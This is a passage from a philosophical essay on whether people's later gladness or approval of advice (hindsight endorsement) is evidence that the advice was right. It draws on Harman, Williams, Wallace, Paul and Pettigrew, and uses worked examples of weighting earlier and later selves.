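People become attached to much more than their children. If the bookkeeper loses her job for reporting the fraud and meets her husband at her next job, she may be glad she reported it for reasons unrelated to the fraud. The longer an evaluator waits to ask her, the more of her life will depend on what she did. Waiting lets slow consequences appear, but it also makes her more likely to be glad for such unrelated reasons.

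Preferences can also change over time without any attachment. Harman discusses Parfit's example of a patient who will have either a very painful operation on Saturday or a less painful one on Sunday. On Thursday he prefers the less painful one. If he wakes on Sunday and can't remember whether he has had the operation, he hopes he had the more painful one on Saturday, because the pain would then be over. Harman thinks both preferences can be reasonable. Someone who has followed painful advice may likewise care less about the pain once it is past, so advisers could score better if their advice hurts early rather than late.

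### Being glad and believing it was right

A hindsight endorsement is a belief that the advice was right, not a preference, so Harman's argument against Reflection for Desires doesn't directly refute scoring advice by such endorsements. The mother could say, "I'm so glad I had him, and I should have waited." If she can separate her gladness from her judgement about whether she should have waited, that judgement is useful evidence about the advice, whichever answer she reaches.

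People may find it hard to separate being glad of a choice from judging that it was right. A mother who is asked whether having her son was right may feel that saying no would mean rejecting him. Harman thinks some deaf adults who oppose cochlear implants for babies make a similar mistake. In her view, they are reasonably glad of their lives and conclude that growing up deaf must have been best for them. This example is controversial because Harman assumes that being deaf is considerably worse than being able to hear. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, disagrees with her analysis of the disability rights literature, though he accepts that foreseeable love doesn't justify a choice like the fourteen-year-old's.

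An evaluator could make the distinction easier to draw by asking about gladness first. Once the mother has said how much she loves her son, she may feel freer to say that she would advise another fourteen-year-old girl to wait. Asking about another girl also keeps the mother's attachment to her son out of the question, since the other girl has no child yet.

### Gauguin's success

Bernard Williams thought that some choices might be justified by what happened afterwards. In his essay *Moral Luck* (1976), he imagined a painter, loosely based on Paul Gauguin, who leaves his family to paint in Tahiti. Nobody can know beforehand whether he'll become a great artist. Williams argued that only success could justify this choice.

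Williams distinguished two ways Gauguin could fail. If an accident on the voyage stops him from painting, his project fails, but he hasn't shown that he was wrong about his talent. If he paints for years and the pictures are poor, he was wrong about his talent, on which his decision depended. Williams thought that only the second failure would show that the choice was unjustified, although in both cases Gauguin would lack the success that could justify it.

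If Williams is right, someone who thinks better of Gauguin's decision after seeing the paintings isn't necessarily showing outcome bias. But his argument defends only some of the judgements found in experiments. When a patient dies in an operation with a known 8% risk of death, the death is more like the accident at sea, because it doesn't show that the physician was wrong about anything.

Success also does less to justify an adviser than to justify Gauguin. Williams accepted that it might justify Gauguin in his own eyes without giving him anything to say to his family, who could still complain. He also recognized that a successful Gauguin would look back from a life that got much of its meaning from the paintings. An adviser who tells a hundred unknown painters to leave their families can't appeal to such a life. Even if one of them becomes a great artist and warmly endorses the advice,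 it has still harmed a hundred families.

R. Jay Wallace denies that even Gauguin's success would justify leaving. In *The View from Here* (2013), he argues that deep attachment to a person or project commits us to affirming the things that made it possible. A mother who is wholeheartedly glad of her son must be glad, on balance, that she conceived him when she did. A successful Gauguin who is equally attached to his work can't regret going to Tahiti. Both can still believe that they made the wrong decision, and Wallace thinks they may be right.

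Wallace extends this argument to the many people whose comfortable lives depend partly on past injustices. If they are deeply attached to those lives, they may be committed to affirming injustices that they sincerely condemn. Hardly anyone would take this as evidence that the injustices were right. An evaluator should therefore not count "I don't regret it" as an endorsement, because people can say this about choices that they think were wrong.

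### Choices that change the chooser

Gauguin didn't know whether he would succeed, but he knew what he wanted. L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) describes choices in which people can't rely on knowing what they will want. Paul thinks people can learn what being a parent is like only by having a first child, which may also change what they care about most. So they can't decide by imagining each future and choosing the one they would prefer. Paul suggests that they can instead consider whether they want to discover what the new life is like and who they will become.

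Moral advice sometimes concerns choices of this kind. Suppose a woman who lives alone and loves her independence asks whether she should take in her late sister's six-year-old son. If she takes him in, she'll learn what raising him is like, but she may come to care much less about independence. If she declines, she will probably keep judging by her old values and never learn what she turned down.

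This difficulty is separate from the errors people make in predicting their feelings. Even if the woman could predict her later happiness exactly, she would still have to decide how much weight to give the values that made her happy. An evaluator who later surveyed women who took in a child and women who declined would face the same question, because the two groups would differ in both knowledge and values.

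### Weighing earlier and later selves

Parfit thought that desire-based theories of reasons have a serious weakness because they can't explain why our future reasons should have any authority now. Shemmer, in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, agrees that future reasons sometimes have this authority. But that doesn't settle how much authority they have when the choice itself will produce them.

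Richard Pettigrew came to this problem after more than a decade of trying to decide whether to adopt a child. He compares a person to a company made up of past, present and future selves, with the present self as its chief executive. The present self should use its own beliefs about what will happen, but it should take the other selves' values into account as well. If we are sure what each option leads to, the value of option *a* is

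V(a) = w₁U₁(a) + w₂U₂(a) + … + wₙUₙ(a),

where Uᵢ(a) is how much the self at time *i* values *a* if the person chooses it, and the weights *w* add up to 1.

Suppose that taking in her nephew (option A) is worth 4 to the woman now and 9 to the person she would become. Declining (option B) is worth 6 to her now and 8 later. Leaving out her past selves, we get:

| Weight on the later self | A: take him in | B: decline | Higher value |
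|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 6.0 | B |
| 1/2 | 6.5 | 7.0 | B |
| 2/3 | 7.3 | 7.3 | Tie |
| 1 | 9.0 | 8.0 | A |

Taking him in scores higher if only her later approval counts, but declining scores higher if her present and later approval count equally. Taking him in scores higher overall only if her later approval counts more than twice as much as her present approval.

In a similar example from Pettigrew, Aneri is choosing between conservation work and joining the police. Conservation work would be worth 6 to her at every stage. Police work is worth only 2 to her past and present selves, but it would be worth 18 to the officer she would become, because the job would teach her to value conformity. She should join if her future self's weight is above 1/4. The threshold is that low only because the officer would value the job nine times as much as Aneri does now.

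Pettigrew thinks these weights should depend on how closely the selves are connected. Selves are closer when they share memories and beliefs, or when one has benefited from the other's sacrifices. He also counts shared values, partly because of Parfit's example of a young Russian nobleman who is a socialist. The nobleman signs a document that will give the land he inherits to the peasants, and asks his wife to promise never to cancel it, even if he later begs her to. Years later, he has lost his ideals and begs her to cancel it. Parfit thinks she should refuse because, in an important sense, the man begging her is not the man she made the promise to.

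Giving less weight to selves with distant values offers some protection against an adviser who wins approval by changing people's values. Suppose both later selves in the nephew example have a weight of 0.7. Option A then wins by 7.5 to 7.4. If taking in the nephew would change the woman's values more than declining would, Pettigrew's rule might lower the weight of the self who takes him in to 0.6. Option A would then score 7.0 and lose.

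Pettigrew argues that the more extreme a future self's values become, the less weight it gets, so extreme enthusiasm can't dominate the decision. This works only if the weight falls fast enough. If an adviser makes someone ten times as enthusiastic and the later self's weight only halves, that self's contribution is still five times as large. Like a limit on how far an adviser may shift someone's preferences, the rule discounts good changes in values along with bad ones.

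The woman's possible selves might also use the rating scale differently, and a 9 from her as a devoted new parent can be averaged with a 6 from her as a contented single woman only if both numbers are on the same scale. Because the average includes only her own possible selves, her nephew's interests count only to the extent that one of those selves values his welfare. The calculation can therefore help her choose in line with her own values without showing what she owes him.

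### Why yes or no can mislead

Pettigrew also objects that "I'll be glad I did it" reasoning compares how much my later self values what I chose with how much that same self values the alternative. He thinks we should instead compare how much my later self values what I chose with how much I would have valued the alternative if I had chosen it.

He illustrates the difference with two menus. On the first, you take a pill that makes you love lemon sorbet and love dark chocolate ice cream even more, and then you get the sorbet. On the second, you take a pill that makes you hate both, but the sorbet slightly more, and then you get the ice cream. The first menu is obviously better, because you get a dessert you love. But everyone who chooses it will wish they had the ice cream instead, while everyone who chooses the second will be glad they avoided the sorbet. A yes-or-no score of whether people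 prefer the dessert they got would therefore give the better menu 0% and the worse one 100%.

Advice can have the same effect by raising people's standards. In Pettigrew's example, Cheragh is deciding whether to write a novel. Writing it would raise her literary standards enough that the novel would disappoint her. Or suppose an adviser persuades a man to visit his lonely neighbour once a month. The visits may teach him how bad her loneliness is, and he may later condemn the advice because he should have gone every week. If the adviser had told him not to bother, he might have stayed satisfied with himself. His criticism would be a good sign, because the advice helped him see how bad her loneliness was.

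### What a realist may still infer

Pettigrew concludes that "I'll be glad I did it" reasoning is always deeply mistaken, even when someone uses it to choose between going for a run and watching a movie. Harman is more forgiving, and her position lets moral realists use hindsight endorsement even though they think that rightness doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes. In her example, working on her paper really was better than seeing the movie, which explained both why she should do it and why she would be glad she did. Harman thinks this is usually the case, so being glad of a choice is normally some evidence that it was right.

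That evidence loses its force in certain circumstances, and Harman gives a partial list. Applied to the bookkeeper, they are:

- Her approval is unreasonable, perhaps because the adviser has flattered her into approving of whatever she does.
- It rests on misleading evidence, such as a false report that her colleague's family is doing well.
- It comes from love or attachment, such as her marriage to someone she met because she lost her job.
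- It comes from being unable to identify with the person she would have become if she had chosen differently.

An evaluator can check the second by telling her the facts and can ask her about the third. The fourth is harder to rule out after a life-changing decision, because she may have no clear idea who that other person would have been.

How much a realist should infer from an endorsement depends on how often people endorse wrong advice. Suppose a piece of advice initially seems equally likely to be right or wrong. If recipients endorse 90% of right advice and 20% of wrong advice, one endorsement raises the probability that it was right from 50% to 82%. If attachment and habit lead them to endorse 60% of wrong advice, the probability rises only to 60%. If they endorse 90% of wrong advice too, it stays at 50%. Nobody can measure these rates directly without knowing which advice was right.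 Evaluators could estimate them from cases on which almost everyone agrees, such as advice to hide a deadly fault in a product, but people may judge harder cases less reliably.

The bookkeeper's endorsement is more convincing if she lost her job and her closest friend by reporting, just as the colleague's approval would be better evidence than the owners'. A mother's verdict is also more convincing if she adores her son but says she should have waited.

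Harman also discusses a stronger test, under which someone should do something if she would reasonably be glad after doing it and would reasonably regret not doing it. None of Harman's examples shows that this test gives a wrong answer. It could still fail if some experiences are so terrible that people reasonably wish they had avoided them even though they chose rightly. Harman considers torture as a possible example, but she doesn't find a clear case and leaves the question open.

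Evaluators could apply a version of this test to groups by asking people on both paths which one was right, as interviewers could have done in the Turnaway Study. If most people who kept quiet about a fraud and most who reported it said that reporting was right, attachment to their own path couldn't explain the answer of those who kept quiet.

However, the test still relies on the recipients' moral judgement. In a city where everyone regards bribery as normal business, contractors who pay bribes may be glad of the contracts they win, while those who refuse may lose their firms and wish they had paid. Both groups would then agree that paying was right. A realist who thinks bribery is wrong would have to ask other people, such as those who use bridges that the bribing contractors built badly.
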